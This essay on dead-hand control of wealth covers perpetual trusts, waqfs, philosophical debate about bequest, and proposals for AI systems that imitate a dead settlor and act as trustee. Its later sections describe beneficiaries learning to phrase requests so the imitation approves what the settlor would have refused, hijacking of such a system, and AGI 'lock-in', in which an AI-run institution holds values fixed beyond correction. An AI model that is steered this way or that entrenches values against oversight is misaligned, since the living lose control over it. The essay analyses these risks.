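Wellington Burt, a Michigan lumber baron who died in 1919, left his children and grandchildren small allowances, comparable to the one he gave his cook, according to CBS News. Most of his fortune was to stay in trust until 21 years after the death of the last grandchild born in his lifetime, about as long as the rule against perpetuities allowed. That grandchild died in 1989, and in 2011 twelve descendants aged 19 to 94 shared more than $100 million, according to ABA Journal's *Perpetuities Rule Finally Ends $100M Waiting Game for Lumber Baron's Heirs*.

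Most of the estate stayed in trust for more than 91 years, but the will did not survive intact. Minnesota law did not allow such a long trust, so mining leases there worth $5 million went early to several children and grandchildren. A second lawsuit ended in a settlement that paid other heirs nearly $750,000, as All About Estates reports in *The Goose that Laid the Golden Egg*.

Burt's trustees could carry out his wishes however much the world changed, because they only had to invest the money and withhold it, not find apprentices or priests. But such simple instructions gave Burt little control over anything except when his descendants would inherit. He did not know who they would be or what they would do with the money.

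### How many endowments last?

These cases cannot provide a survival rate, because historians study them for being unusually large, old or strange. Estimating one would require following every endowment created in some period, including those that merged or ran out of money, and separating failures from foundations that closed on purpose, like Julius Rosenwald's. Such figures are scarce for modern foundations and charities.

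One of the few available figures is for Ottoman "cash waqfs", which held money instead of land and lent it at interest. Only about a fifth lasted more than a century. The historian Murat Çizakça, whose work Kuran reports, blames the fixed interest rates in their deeds, which kept the waqfs from charging more when market rates rose. In eighteenth-century Bursa, some managers borrowed their own waqf's money at the fixed rate, lent it on at a higher one, and kept the difference.

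If each fund faced the same risk of failure every year, a one-in-five chance of lasting a century would mean an annual risk of about 1.6 per cent. Half the funds would be gone after 43 years, and only one in 25 would last 200. For an even chance of lasting a thousand years, a fund would need an annual risk below 0.07 per cent. Real risks vary, and land was probably safer than a loan fund with a fixed rate.

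### What a founder can prevent

| Cause of failure | Example | What the founder could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Obsolete purpose | Franklin's loans to apprentices | Described the aim more broadly, for example as helping young people start in a trade |
| Fees and poor returns | Fixed interest rates in cash waqfs | Let managers set the rate, and limited their costs |
| Drift among trustees | The Jerusalem soup kitchen described below | Defined the beneficiaries clearly and paid for outside checks |
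| Litigation by heirs | The suits over Burt's estate | Left the heirs enough to make a lawsuit unattractive |
| Confiscation | The chantries | Very little, except to spend the money sooner |

The remedies for obsolescence and drift work against each other. Hurrem, the wife of Suleyman the Magnificent, endowed the Jerusalem complex in 1552 with 26 villages to support a mosque, pilgrim hostels and a huge soup kitchen. Her deed defined the beneficiaries broadly, including the poor, the weak and devout Muslims living near the holy places. By the eighteenth century some of the city's richest families were drawing income from the fund, and an Ottoman governor had got himself onto its payroll. A narrower deed would have made this harder, but Franklin's bequest shows how a narrow class of beneficiaries can disappear. A founder can reduce the conflict by giving managers wide powers and appointing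 someone else to oversee them, although the overseers may also drift from the founder's wishes.

Founders have more influence over costs and returns. Franklin could have allowed his managers to charge market rates and pay someone to collect the debts. He could not have foreseen two centuries of financial crises, but the Philadelphia losses of the 1830s came largely from ordinary neglect. Good drafting does not keep heirs out of court, as Thellusson's will showed. A generous inheritance makes a challenge less tempting, but it cannot bind descendants born later who see a large fund they are not allowed to touch.

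Confiscation is the hardest cause to prevent, because the state that enforces a founder's terms can also change the law. Founders of waqfs and chantries both relied on religion to restrain rulers. This often worked for waqfs for centuries, but a change of religion gave the government its reason to take everything the chantries had. Spreading property across several countries might help, though it exposes the endowment to more governments. A founder can also avoid later confiscation by spending the money within a generation, as Rosenwald did.

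## Whether the wishes of the dead should bind the living

When Parliament closed the chantries, it took money that people had left in the belief that a priest would pray for them for ever. Whether this wronged them depends on whether the dead can have claims on the living. Defenders of posthumous control have usually argued either that such claims follow from owning property, or that everyone benefits if the law treats the dead as if they had them.

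### Bequest as a postponed gift

Lam traces the modern property-based argument to the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, writing in 1625. According to this argument, an owner may give property away on conditions, including that the gift take effect at a later date, and that date may fall after the owner's death. The recipient can refuse, so the offer leaves nobody worse off. Grotius based even inheritance without a will on the owner's wishes. He held that the law should give the property to whomever the owner would probably have chosen, since nobody means to leave it to the first person who takes it.

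Lam objects that this assumes ownership outlasts the owner. Agnes cannot give Peter a car she has already sold, and if death ends her ownership as a sale does, she cannot give him her house after she dies either. Adam Smith noticed the timing problem in his Glasgow lectures of 1762–63. A will gives Peter no right while Agnes is alive, because she can still change it, and it takes effect just as she loses the power to give anything. This is a good objection to wills but a weaker one to trusts that settlors create while alive. If Agnes irrevocably transfers the house to a bank in trust when she is 60, she gives it away while she still owns it.

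A trust differs from an ordinary gift, though. Jacques (2019), in *Property and the Interests of Things*, questions the usual view that a trust simply passes control from one owner to the next. If Agnes gives Joan a watch, Joan can sell it. If Agnes puts $15 million in trust, Joan receives payments on Agnes's terms, and nobody has the freedom over the money that Agnes had. The right to give things away therefore explains why Agnes may part with the money better than why she may keep directing it.

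John Locke thought people came to own things by mixing their labour with what God had given everyone in common. He saw that on this theory a dead person's property might return to the common stock. He called bequest a natural right but, according to Lam, never defended that claim. He argued instead that children have a right to inherit because their parents have a duty to care for them. That argument counts against the freedom to make any will one likes.

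In *Principles of Political Economy with some of their Applications to Social Philosophy* (1848), John Stuart Mill tried to settle the matter by defining property as a right to dispose of what one has produced or has received by gift or fair agreement. He concluded that bequest was part of the idea of property, but that a relative's right to inherit was not. He later changed his mind, writing that property "is not some one thing, identical throughout history". The later view seems right, because a country could protect ownership and gifts during life but divide every estate equally at death, and its citizens would still have private property.

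The political theorist Lamb (2014) concludes in *The power to bequeath* that none of the classic accounts of property justifies bequest. Governments may still have good reasons to allow it, but those reasons must come from something other than ownership itself.

### Saving and giving

The economic argument for bequest does not require the dead to have rights. Lechterman (2023), in *That the Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, gives the example of an older person who loves the local theatre but may need her savings for medical care. If she could give only while alive, every donation would increase her risk of running short. Bequest lets her keep her savings while she needs them and leave the theatre whatever remains. It also gives people a reason to save instead of spending everything before they die, and to build businesses their children can take over.

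This is a strong case for letting people leave money outright, but a much weaker one for letting them attach conditions, since the theatre lover gets all these benefits without telling the company which plays to stage in 2090. A defender of conditions must also argue that people will save or give more if they can control the details. Lechterman believes this about charitable donors, who in his view enjoy expressing their own judgement about what the public needs. He also cites the law professor Brian Galle's doubts about how strongly bequests encourage saving.

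Rakowski (2005), in *The future reach of the disembodied will*, extends the economic argument to private trusts that never end. He thinks the extra work and saving by people who want such trusts probably outweigh the drawbacks, provided that the trustees can sell or mortgage the property. But the argument should count only the work and saving beyond what people would do for a trust lasting the century or so that the old rule against perpetuities allowed. If a founder would have worked just as hard for a hundred-year trust, society gets nothing in return for letting the trust continue after that. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff's thin evidence from before 1986 gives little support to the idea that people will work and save much more for control beyond the first century.

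Lam spends only one paragraph on the economic argument. He mocks the idea that children need the prospect of an inheritance to treat their parents well, and he says that foundations with a closing date do more good than perpetual ones, but neither point answers the example of the theatre lover.

### The earth belongs to the living

In *Book III* of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith argued that entails rested on "the most absurd of all suppositions", namely that later generations have a lesser right to the earth than people who died centuries ago. He allowed that entails might once have been reasonable, when a great estate was like a small principality and one reckless owner could endanger thousands of people. But he thought this justification no longer applied once the law protected small estates as well as large ones.

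Thomas Jefferson turned a similar thought into a time limit in the *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison (1789)*. The earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living, he wrote, meaning that they may use it and take what it produces. He argued that an owner's land returns to society at death, and that an heir receives it only because society's law allows it. He put the length of a generation at 19 years, rounding up from French mortality tables, which showed that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead within 18 years and 8 months. After 19 years, the people who had agreed to a law or a public debt would no longer be a majority, so he thought it should lapse. He applied the principle to entailed land and to old gifts to churches, hospitals and colleges, so on his timetable Merton College's endowment would have needed about forty renewals by now.

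Jefferson's theory allows wills. Society may give a dead owner's land to the person named in the will, and the living may find that rule useful. But Jefferson thought that the power to repeal the laws enforcing dead-hand control was not enough to make it harmless, because factions, bribery and unequal representation stop majorities from using that power. The long survival of the American tax exemption for dynasty trusts supports his view.

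James Madison replied the following February, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, that nature gives the living a right only to the earth in its natural state. He argued that the improvements made by the dead leave the living with a debt, which they can repay only by carrying out the wishes that came with those improvements. He also warned that if the laws behind property expired every 19 years, property would lose its value and people would fight over it.

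This is the best reply to Jefferson, since share portfolios and hospitals exist only because somebody saved the money or built them. Madison also limited the debt to what the dead had contributed. He was discussing public debts, but the test suits private gifts too. A founder who pays for a hospital can reasonably ask for her name over the door. The condition that cost Paul Smith's College a $20 million rescue is harder to defend on this test, unless the founder's land was worth at least as much to the college.

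Thomas Paine was more scornful, calling rule by the dead "the most ridiculous and insolent of all tyrannies" in *Rights of Man* (1791). He later called every generation "tenants for life in the great freehold of rights". He was attacking the claim that an earlier Parliament could bind the English for ever. A private will takes less from the living than such a claim, because it governs only what one person owned.

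Hegel objected to free bequest for a different reason. He thought property belonged to the family in common, so the family's claims rather than the owner's whims should decide where it goes at death. The reserved share in French law is similar. Hegel's argument supports Daniel Shapira's claim against his father, but it gives no claim to the public or to people outside the family, and it would let someone without relatives leave their property as they liked.

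### Lam's comparison with votes and businesses

Lam argues that people who reject other kinds of power for the dead cannot consistently accept power over wealth. His argument runs as follows.

1. The dead should not vote. Lam imagines a law that lets people write a "perpetual vote" for some party into their wills. Dead voters would not have to live with the results and could never learn anything new, and their votes would dilute those of the living.
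2. The law does not let founders make business decisions after death. A manufacturer cannot order that her factory stay in her home town for ever, and a company that had to obey such orders might soon fail.
3. In life, people can make conditional and delayed commitments about votes and business as well as about gifts. Two senators can agree to support each other's bills, and an owner can promise to keep a factory in a town for ten years if the town cuts its taxes. People also care what becomes of their causes and companies after they die.
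4. The public interest justifies ending the first two kinds of power at death, and it applies equally to private wealth.
5. There is therefore no relevant difference, and power over wealth should end at death too.

Lam considers the objection that businesses deal with the public in a way that private owners do not. In some places, for example, the law forbids a baker to refuse to make a cake for a gay wedding but lets a customer refuse to buy from a baker who supports gay marriage. He replies that the rich also depend on public institutions, such as the courts and the Federal Reserve, and that it matters to everyone whether a fortune goes to medicine or to guinea pigs. He finds it artificial for an owner's rights over a machine to end at death while her rights over the dollars it earned continue.

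The comparison with votes fails at the third step. While she is alive, Agnes can give Peter her house but not her vote. The two senators can make a bargain, but no court will enforce it. A vote is an equal share in a joint decision, and the shares would not be equal if people could collect other people's votes. The law already treats votes differently from wealth during life, so it is unsurprising that it also does so at death.

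The claim about businesses misstates the law. Lam himself mentions that Milton Hershey put his whole chocolate business under a trust to fund a school for orphans in perpetuity. Foundations control the Danish companies Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk. A founder whose shares carry extra votes can leave them to trustees with instructions never to sell, as Joseph Pulitzer tried to do with his newspaper company. Living managers make the daily decisions, so Lam is right that a founder cannot run a company after death. But a founder can decide who will control it and who will benefit from its profits, and most trusts do the same with other wealth.

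These companies support Lam's view that business assets and private wealth are alike, but they remove the reason for thinking that posthumous control of both must end. Someone who sees nothing wrong with Hershey's school can agree that the two are alike and still accept posthumous control of both. Lam would then have to show that posthumous control of companies is itself unjust.

Lam's explanation of what is wrong with dead voters is better than the comparison he builds on it. The dead cannot learn and do not have to live with what they ordered, which is a reason to distrust instructions that keep operating after death. But this does not justify stopping Agnes from leaving Peter a house outright, because Peter is alive and can decide what to do with it. Lam's argument therefore does not support his rejection of all freedom of disposition.

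### If the dead owned everything

Lam also imagines a world in which every owner is a "Maximal Scrooge" who orders the state to keep all their property unspent after they die. Eventually the living would own nothing and would only guard the wealth of the dead from one another. Lam argues that if this world is unjust, so is the principle of perpetual control that permits it.

A natural reply is that many harmless freedoms would be disastrous if everyone used them to the full. People are free not to farm, for instance, but everyone would starve if nobody farmed. On this view, the example shows only that the dead must not control too much. Lechterman's defence of perpetual charities fits this reply. He points out that founders supply only part of the money for good causes, that the living can fund others, and that a legislature can override a trust on any matter of basic justice. He concedes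 that the danger was more serious when most wealth was land.

Even small amounts of tied wealth add up if nothing releases them. Suppose each generation ties up 5 per cent of the wealth it freely owns, and that tied and free wealth grow at the same rate. After *n* generations the dead control a share of 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 40 per cent after ten generations and 92 per cent after fifty. But if a fifth of tied wealth also becomes free each generation, because trusts end or courts and legislatures release it, the share never rises above 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.20), or 20 per cent.

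The example therefore refutes the case for unlimited control by the dead. It also counts against modest control that lasts for ever, as the huge holdings of the Ottoman waqfs suggest. It does not refute the case for control that ends after a century, or for perpetual trusts in a country whose institutions regularly break them up.

### Posthumous harm

If ignoring Agnes's wishes after her death would harm her, the living have a reason to respect them, whichever theory of property is correct. Some everyday judgements suggest that people could be harmed after death. Most people think it wrong to spread malicious lies about a dead woman, to throw away the manuscript she longed to publish, or to keep her locket after promising her that her grandson would have it.

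It is hard to say when the harm happens. Suppose Agnes spends the 1990s planning a home for retired nurses and dies in 2000, and in 2010 her trustees close it for no good reason. Agnes no longer exists in 2010 to be harmed, while in 1995 she was content and nothing had gone wrong. Saying that the closure harmed her in 1995 seems to imply that a later event caused an earlier harm.

The philosopher George Pitcher offered a solution in *The Misfortunes of the Dead* (1984). On his account, the living Agnes suffers the harm, and the closure in 2010 makes it true that she was working all along for something that would fail. The closure doesn't have to cause anything in the past. Pitcher wrote that if the world ended during the next president's term, it would be true of today's president that he was the second to last, though nothing had changed him. Joel Feinberg, a philosopher of law, adopted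 this answer in *Harm to Others*. Lechterman notes that Feinberg had by then given up his earlier claim that a person's interests survive death, though Feinberg still accepted the idea of posthumous harm.

Pitcher's answer deals with the puzzle about causes, but not with whether a failure that Agnes never felt is bad *for her*. Many people would say that a husband whose wife secretly despises him is worse off even if he never finds out. Anyone who agrees already accepts that a person's life can go badly in ways the person does not notice. Those who think only experience matters will deny that either Agnes or the husband is worse off.

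Lam explains the everyday judgements by the interests of the living. Lies about a dead woman hurt her family and show the liar's bad character. If no living person cares and the lie reveals nothing bad about the liar, Lam sees no wrong in it. This explanation works fairly well for lies but less well for the promise to hand over the locket. Keeping the locket shows bad character because the promise gave a reason to hand it over, and it is hard to say what that reason was if the woman's claim ended when she died.

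Lam accepts that something bad happens when a person's life's work comes to nothing, but he denies that this harms the person or creates a right. He then supposes that it does harm them. In his example, a man who has devoted his life to a homeopathic cure for pneumonia asks on his deathbed for his book to be published. His survivors know the book is dangerous but publish it out of respect, and hundreds of readers die. Lam argues that if the dead can be harmed when their projects come to nothing, they can also be harmed when the living carry out those projects with disastrous results. He concludes that the living must judge which projects are good, and that the dead man's wish adds nothing to their reasons.

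The example shows that other considerations can outweigh a dead person's wish, but not that the wish has no weight, because everything in the story counts against publishing. A better test is a harmless wish that the living would slightly prefer not to follow. If Agnes asked her grandchildren to keep a bench in the garden where her husband used to sit, and they slightly preferred a flower bed, most people would think her request gave them some reason to keep the bench. It would be a weak reason, and hardly one for a court to enforce. Lam rightly doubts that duties of this kind, between people who knew each other, can support permanent obligations on public institutions.

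### Claims, time and strangers

People arguing about dead-hand control often conflate three questions: whether the dead have claims at all, whether those claims fade, and whether they bind people the founder never knew. Someone can answer yes to one and no to another, and Adam Smith addressed them separately in his Glasgow lectures.

Smith thought the living had a reason to respect a will. The German jurist Samuel Pufendorf had appealed to the immortality of the soul, which meant that the dead owner still existed and could still have wishes. Smith's simpler explanation was the respect people feel for anyone who is dying. They imagine what the dead man would think if he looked up from the grave and saw them ignoring his wishes. Like Lam, Smith started from the feelings of the living, but he thought those feelings were a good enough basis for enforcing wills.

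Smith also believed that this respect soon wears off, and that people care no more about the will of a man who died a century ago than if he had never lived. But Boston and Philadelphia waited 200 years for Benjamin Franklin's money, which shows that such respect can last much longer. Pitcher's theory also gives no reason for the claim of the dead to fade. If closing the nurses' home in 2010 harms the Agnes of 1995, so does closing it in 2110.

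A better reason for giving old instructions less weight is that the founder's knowledge goes out of date. Thomas Betton, an Englishman who died in 1723, permanently dedicated half the income of his estate to ransoming British slaves in Turkey and North Africa. The trade in such slaves ended in the 1830s. Bryan Mullanphy of St Louis, who died in 1851, left money for poor travellers on their way to settle the West, but within a few decades hardly any such travellers remained. Lechterman contrasts these cases with a disagreement over principle. In 1961 Marie Robertson gave Princeton University money to train students for government service. After her death the university also spent it on students going into other kinds of public service, and her family objected. She may have thought that governments should do their own work instead of paying contractors, and that view does not become false with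 time.

Lechterman argues that the law should set aside instructions that rest on plain mistakes but keep those that are merely controversial, since old opinions can help people question present prejudices. He proposes automatic reviews of perpetual charities, perhaps by random audit, because courts now act only if someone brings a case. The distinction between mistaken and controversial instructions is useful, but a reviewer who dislikes a founder's principles will be tempted to call them mistakes.

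The remaining question concerns people the dead never met, and an instruction's age does not show whether it affects such people. If Agnes leaves a pension to the baby Joan, who lives to 95, the instruction will be very old but still benefit someone Agnes knew. If Peter has another child a year after Agnes dies, her instructions about that child are recent but concern someone she never met. Smith would have let the dying divide their property only among people already alive, because he thought nobody could feel affection for people not yet born. Hobhouse later took much the same position.

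Rakowski disagrees, finding no leading theory of distributive justice that forbids people from providing for their descendants forever. Several libertarian theories would leave the choice to the owner. He argues that liberal egalitarians, who value both fair shares and individual freedom, should allow perpetual trusts and tax them for the benefit of the less fortunate.

He may well be right about shares of wealth. A tax can correct the unfairness of one family having too much, however long its trust lasts. But a descendant who will receive $1 million only if she marries within her great-great-grandfather's faith is not short of money, and taxing the trust would not remove her complaint. Her ancestor set that condition without knowing her or the world she would live in, whereas a father who does this to his son can at least claim to know him.

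## AI systems as trustees for the dead

Arthur Hobhouse thought a founder's authority should extend only to the people and events the founder could foresee. In 2025 two American lawyers, Stephen Murphy and David Hirsch, proposed a way round this limit. An AI system trained on the settlor's records would predict what the settlor would have wanted in each new situation, for as long as the trust lasted.

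### Learning from the settlor

Murphy explains that the system would learn from the settlor's emails, texts, social media posts and journals, and from answers to hypothetical questions. A settlor named Agnes might spend an afternoon a month on imaginary cases, such as whether a grandson who leaves medical school to join a band should keep his allowance. After her death, the trustee would describe real cases to the system, which would predict her answer. Murphy would have liked to ask such a system whether Joseph Pulitzer would still have wanted to keep his newspaper once it was losing money.

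*The Virtual Clone Trustee*, an article by lawyers at the firm Meltzer Lippe, imagines a client's identical twin who shares all the client's values and never dies, and suggests that this twin would be the perfect trustee. *ZombAIs* (Schafer, 2010) worked out a version of this idea before modern language models existed. Researchers had struggled to build software that could decide cases like a judge, because judges disagree about the right answer and publish too few decisions for a system to learn from. A will avoids both problems, since one person writes the rules, can answer as many training questions as the system needs, and can say which of the system's answers are correct.

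Schafer's example is a will that leaves everything to "my grandchildren". After the testator dies, the family discovers that a son had a secret child. A judge can only guess whether the testator would have included the child, but an AI system might predict the answer from what the testator had said about heredity, upbringing and family loyalty. The testator would test the system on new questions while alive, and a court could use the record of right and wrong answers to decide how far to trust it. Schafer thought the system would already be a success if it did better than a judge who had never met the testator and had only the will to read.

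That standard is reasonable for interpreting a disputed word, because Agnes had some idea of her family when she wrote "my grandchildren". It is much harder to apply to a decision about something that did not exist in her lifetime.

Murphy describes a range of roles for an AI system. At the cautious end, a human trustee asks its advice and may ignore it. Murphy compares this to a living "letter of wishes", the informal note in which many settlors explain how they hope a trustee will use its discretion. The system could also share decisions with human co-trustees, or act as a trust protector. At the other end, it makes most decisions with very little human oversight.

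Even an AI that only advised trustees could have a great deal of influence. In *The Fifth Inheritance*, Annino (2026) imagines a family council, four generations on, that asks its founder's AI model what grandmother would have done. Annino, an estates lawyer, wonders "whether anyone feels free to disagree" with the answer. The worry comes from long experience of families, though Annino offers no actual case. Nervous trustees would have a further reason to follow the system's advice, because they could then say they had done what the settlor wanted and would not have to explain why they had departed from it.

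### Who would be the trustee?

Software cannot be a trustee under current law. Most American states allow only individuals and certain organisations, such as banks and trust companies, to serve as trustees, and a beneficiary cannot sue a program for money it has lost. English law has the same result. *AI and trusteeship* (Brown, 2025) explains that trustees may delegate some of their work, but only to people or organisations that can bear legal responsibility.

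Brown also argues that trusteeship needs human judgement, and gives the example of a trust that held nearly all the shares in a company with a hotel in Torquay. One beneficiary was entitled to 46/80 of the shares and asked the trustee to hand them over. The court refused, because a majority stake brings control of the company and is therefore worth more than 46/80 of the total value. The trustee had to sell all the shares and divide the money. Brown's claim that current AI can't reason this way is unconvincing, because today's models can easily explain why a controlling stake is worth extra. The objection about legal responsibility is stronger because it applies however capable the system is. Anselmo Reyes, one of the scholars Brown is answering, thinks that with law reform and human protectors, AI could be an acceptable trustee, and cheaper and more consistent than a person.

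Murphy and Hirsch suggest making a limited liability company the trustee. A human manager would run the company, and its operating agreement would require the manager to follow the AI system's directions. Murphy says the manager would also protect the trust from the system's errors, but a manager who must obey the system could not stop a payment to a grandson it had made up. If the manager may refuse bad directions, the trust again depends on a living person's judgement. The state would also have to allow this kind of company to act as trustee.

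American trustees already have more room to use AI for investment. Most states have adopted the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, which lets a trustee delegate investment to an "agent" but does not define the word. *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine* (Palkowski 2026) argues that an AI system could probably qualify if the trustee chooses it carefully, limits its authority and keeps checking its results. But Palkowski notes that trustees should not delegate core decisions about whom to pay, and those are the decisions a settlor would most want to leave to a system trained on her own views.

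It may be hard to hold anyone responsible when an AI system managing a trust fails. Erskine (2026), in *The Fiduciary Vacuum*, describes a directed trust that several states already allow. The investment adviser owes the beneficiaries none of a trustee's usual duties, the bank serving as trustee is excused for obeying the adviser, and the terms keep the trust secret from the beneficiaries. In Erskine's example, the adviser lets an AI system move the money without checking each decision, and it makes a disastrous choice. The heirs have nobody to sue, and may never learn that there was a trust. Most of this gap comes from trust law, since a careless human adviser could do the same damage in the same trust. But Erskine argues that people tend to defer to automated systems even when the systems are wrong, and that people will check them even less if they face no penalty for a mistake.

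Murphy and Hirsch concede several other problems. If Agnes keeps too much control through the system, the trust's assets may count as part of her taxable estate or be within her creditors' reach. This risk seems greatest if the system starts directing payments while she is alive. Her private records could leak or become evidence in a family lawsuit, and Joan might then read what Agnes really thought of her husband. New laws on automated decisions may also apply. Schafer adds that a hacker could take over the system and keep issuing instructions in the dead person's name. Murphy and Hirsch conclude that the question might not be whether such a system can be put in place, "but whether it should be", in a passage quoted by McGuireWoods, the firm where both are partners.

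### How well can a model imitate one person?

The most favourable evidence comes from simulations based on two-hour interviews. *AI Awareness* (2025), a review of AI research, reports that a 2024 project simulated more than 1,000 real people and predicted their survey answers with 85 per cent fidelity. The researchers measured this relative to how consistently the same people repeated their own answers two weeks later, so the simulations got fewer than 85 per cent of the answers right.

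The project's updated paper, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), uses Claude Opus 5.5, a current Anthropic model. The researchers give the model a participant's interview transcript, answers to other survey questions, or both, then ask it up to four new questions at a time and compare its answers with the participant's. Simulations based on this material are more accurate than those based only on a few demographic facts or a short self-description. This supports Murphy's view that a settlor who supplies more data will get a better imitation.

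Tests on more varied questions have been less encouraging. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng and colleagues gave models each person's answers to more than 500 questions and compared the resulting "digital twins" with the real people. Across 19 studies and 164 outcomes, including attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation, the twins did only marginally better than generic AI personas. They were too alike, relied on stereotypes and were more rational than the people they imitated. A system with these faults might decide Agnes's cases as a typical rich widow of her generation would, and heirs who had never met her would have no way to tell.

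Peng's result matters more for trusts than the 85 per cent figure does, because a trustee will usually need answers to questions unlike those in the training data. Models have improved a good deal since 2025, and newer ones may do better. But a stronger model cannot recover an opinion that Agnes never expressed and her records don't imply.

An imitation can also give answers that each sound right but are inconsistent with one another. *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (2025) tests for this by surveying simulated people on what they prefer and how open they are to persuasion, then having them talk to one another. If an agent opposes something and is hard to persuade, but ends up agreeing, its behaviour contradicts its profile. In a trust, this could defeat a settlor's firm wishes. If Joan can question the system as often as she likes, she may learn how to word a request so that her grandmother's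 imitation agrees to something her grandmother would have refused.

A court choosing a trustee would want to know whether an AI system does better than someone who knew the settlor. *Who are you?* (2026) reports that earlier tests did not make that comparison. It introduces a "Personal Imitation Game", in which a machine and a human each impersonate the same person, to test whether the machine can be more convincing than the person's own friends. Friends are the right comparison for an AI trustee in a trust's first decades, though it is easier to hold a convincing conversation than to make the correct decision about the trust's money. After a century, no friends are left, and the alternative to the AI is a bank officer who knows the settlor only from a file.

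All these tests rely on a living person to supply the correct answers. Once Agnes is dead, nobody can say whether the system is right, and its record during her lifetime becomes less relevant as the world changes. Schafer admits that his proposal assumes a person's moral views stay the same while circumstances change, an assumption he calls "highly unrealistic". He writes that anyone who remembers the ideals of their youth will see the problem.

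The question put to the system is also ambiguous, because a trustee in 2060 might want to know what Agnes would say if she arrived straight from 2000 or if she had lived through the sixty years in between. A system trained on the papers of Senator Bacon, who made his will in 1911, would presumably have kept his park in Macon whites-only in the 1960s. His papers could not show whether another fifty years would have changed his mind. Researchers could learn something about how well a system predicts such changes by training it on what people wrote thirty years ago and having it predict what those people think now. That would still be easier than an AI trustee's task, because the system would be predicting the views of living people over a period whose history it already had.

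### When the founder always has an answer

Courts and trustees have often been able to adapt old trusts because the founder's intentions no longer settled what to do. The table lists some of the doctrines that depend on such gaps. Its last column gives arguments that lawyers might make about an AI system that always gives an answer about what the founder intended, and these are inferred from the doctrines.

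| Doctrine | What it assumes about the founder | What an AI system might change |
|---|---|---|
| Cy-près | The founder chose no workable substitute for a failed purpose | The founder could appoint the system to choose one, leaving the court little to decide |
| Equitable deviation | The settlor did not foresee what has happened | The trustee could argue that the settlor provided for it by appointing the system |
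| Claflin doctrine | A judge has to work out which of the settlor's purposes were material | The system could say that every term was |
| Trustee's discretion | The settlor left decisions to someone who would know the facts | The system could make those decisions in the settlor's name |
| Rule against perpetuities, as Hobhouse explained it | The settlor cannot judge people not yet born | Defenders of perpetual trusts could claim that the settlor now can |

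AI trustees would most change the dead hand paradox, Pennell and Weisbord's trade-off between specific terms and lasting ones. Agnes could write "support my descendants as the trustee thinks best", and an AI trustee would decide each case by predicting her opinion, so she would no longer have to give up control to make the trust last.

This would sometimes help Agnes's heirs. It might release Joan from an outdated condition without the cost of a lawsuit, just as a good imitation of Adelbert Claflin's father might have let Adelbert have his money early. The danger is that the system would answer just as readily where Agnes had no opinion. A human trustee who finds nothing in the file knows the decision is theirs, but a fluent answer in Agnes's voice would hide the fact that she had no view.

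Some existing rules would still work because they do not depend on what the particular founder wanted. For example, an English rule lets adult beneficiaries end a trust together. A review in Jotwell notes that the Uniform Trust Code presumes that every charitable founder had a general charitable intent. Opponents have 21 years to try to disprove this, after which the presumption is conclusive. An AI system's claim that its founder would rather have given the money back to the family would then make no difference, though a judge might still consider its views on which new purpose was closest to the old one.

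*Beyond Donor Intent* proposes letting courts approve a new charitable purpose that a "reasonable donor" would accept, to spare charities costly arguments about what one donor wanted. A living judge would still make the decision, even if an AI system could be used to settle those arguments.

### Two cases for stricter limits

Edwards, Schafer and Harbinja (2020), in *On Living and Undead Wills*, expected AI to give people more control over what happens to their estates. Catanzaro (2024), in *Algorithmic Dead Hands*, sees this as a reason for lawmakers to reconsider their retreat from the "strict formalism" of the rule against perpetuities. Catanzaro argues that legislators weakened the rule without anticipating that a machine might go on carrying out a dead person's intentions. The result would be a new kind of perpetuity, with property that nobody can sell, extreme concentrations of wealth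 and heirs who cannot run their own lives.

The prediction that property would become unsaleable seems too strong, because a trustee with a power of sale can sell shares or land whether or not it consults an AI system. The argument about heirs is better. Defenders of perpetual trusts say that living trustees and beneficiaries will adapt them, which is much less reassuring if the trustee must first ask an AI imitation of the founder. A strict rule would end Agnes's trust after about a century, however good the imitation was. But restoring the rule would not restrain the system during that century, and it would not affect perpetual foundations.

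A time limit on the AI system itself would close both gaps. Schafer's play *Digital Pharaohs* is about a referendum on deleting people's "legacy AIs" twenty years after their deaths. In one scene, relatives cannot use their own kitchen because a dead uncle permanently set the cleaning robot's schedule, and they fear that his trust will cut their allowance if they change it. If the law required deletion after twenty years, Agnes's trust could continue, but a living trustee would have to make its decisions. Twenty years is also roughly how long her opinions would remain a useful guide to her family's affairs.

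Crawford's *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem* (2026) examines purpose trusts, which carry out a purpose instead of benefiting named people. Traditionally, every private trust needed identifiable beneficiaries. Crawford argues that this rule was a means of enforcement, because it ensured that somebody with a legal claim was watching the trustee. American law now allows trusts for pets and for frozen human remains, and Crawford thinks it would probably allow one that maintained an AI companion forever. Pets die, but software can run for as long as somebody pays for it, and it has no legal right to challenge a trustee who wastes the money.

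Crawford would put time limits on purpose trusts, cap the money a settlor can tie up in them, and impose stricter duties and more oversight on their trustees. This is compatible with Crawford's 2012 reply to Waggoner's attack on perpetual family trusts, since a family trust has beneficiaries who can sue. The caps and time limits would work well against AI because a court could apply them without knowing what the settlor wanted. They would cover a trust set up to keep an AI imitation of the settlor running, but apparently not a family trust that used the imitation to decide whom to pay. The beneficiaries of such a family trust could go to court, but that might not help them much if its terms required the trustee to follow the system. They could sue a trustee that ignored it, but would struggle to find a claim against one that obeyed it in good faith.

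## Whether controllers of advanced AI could make their values permanent

A court can overrule an AI trustee because the trust's money is held by a bank that obeys court orders, but this check would not work against founders whose AI systems ran the economy and the army. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that such founders could set up an institution that would pursue their goals for at least millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. Writers on AI call this "lock-in", a state in which some values or institutions are very unlikely to change for a very long time.

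The argument assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person, but it does not require superhuman AI. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that lock-in would be feasible and leave open whether anyone would choose it. They also assume that developers have some time after AGI is invented to make it stable enough. Their largest assumption is that the institution starts with uncontested economic and military dominance, which is unlike anything a settlor has ever had. It might get this dominance if most of the world's powers agreed to create it.

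### The argument in three parts

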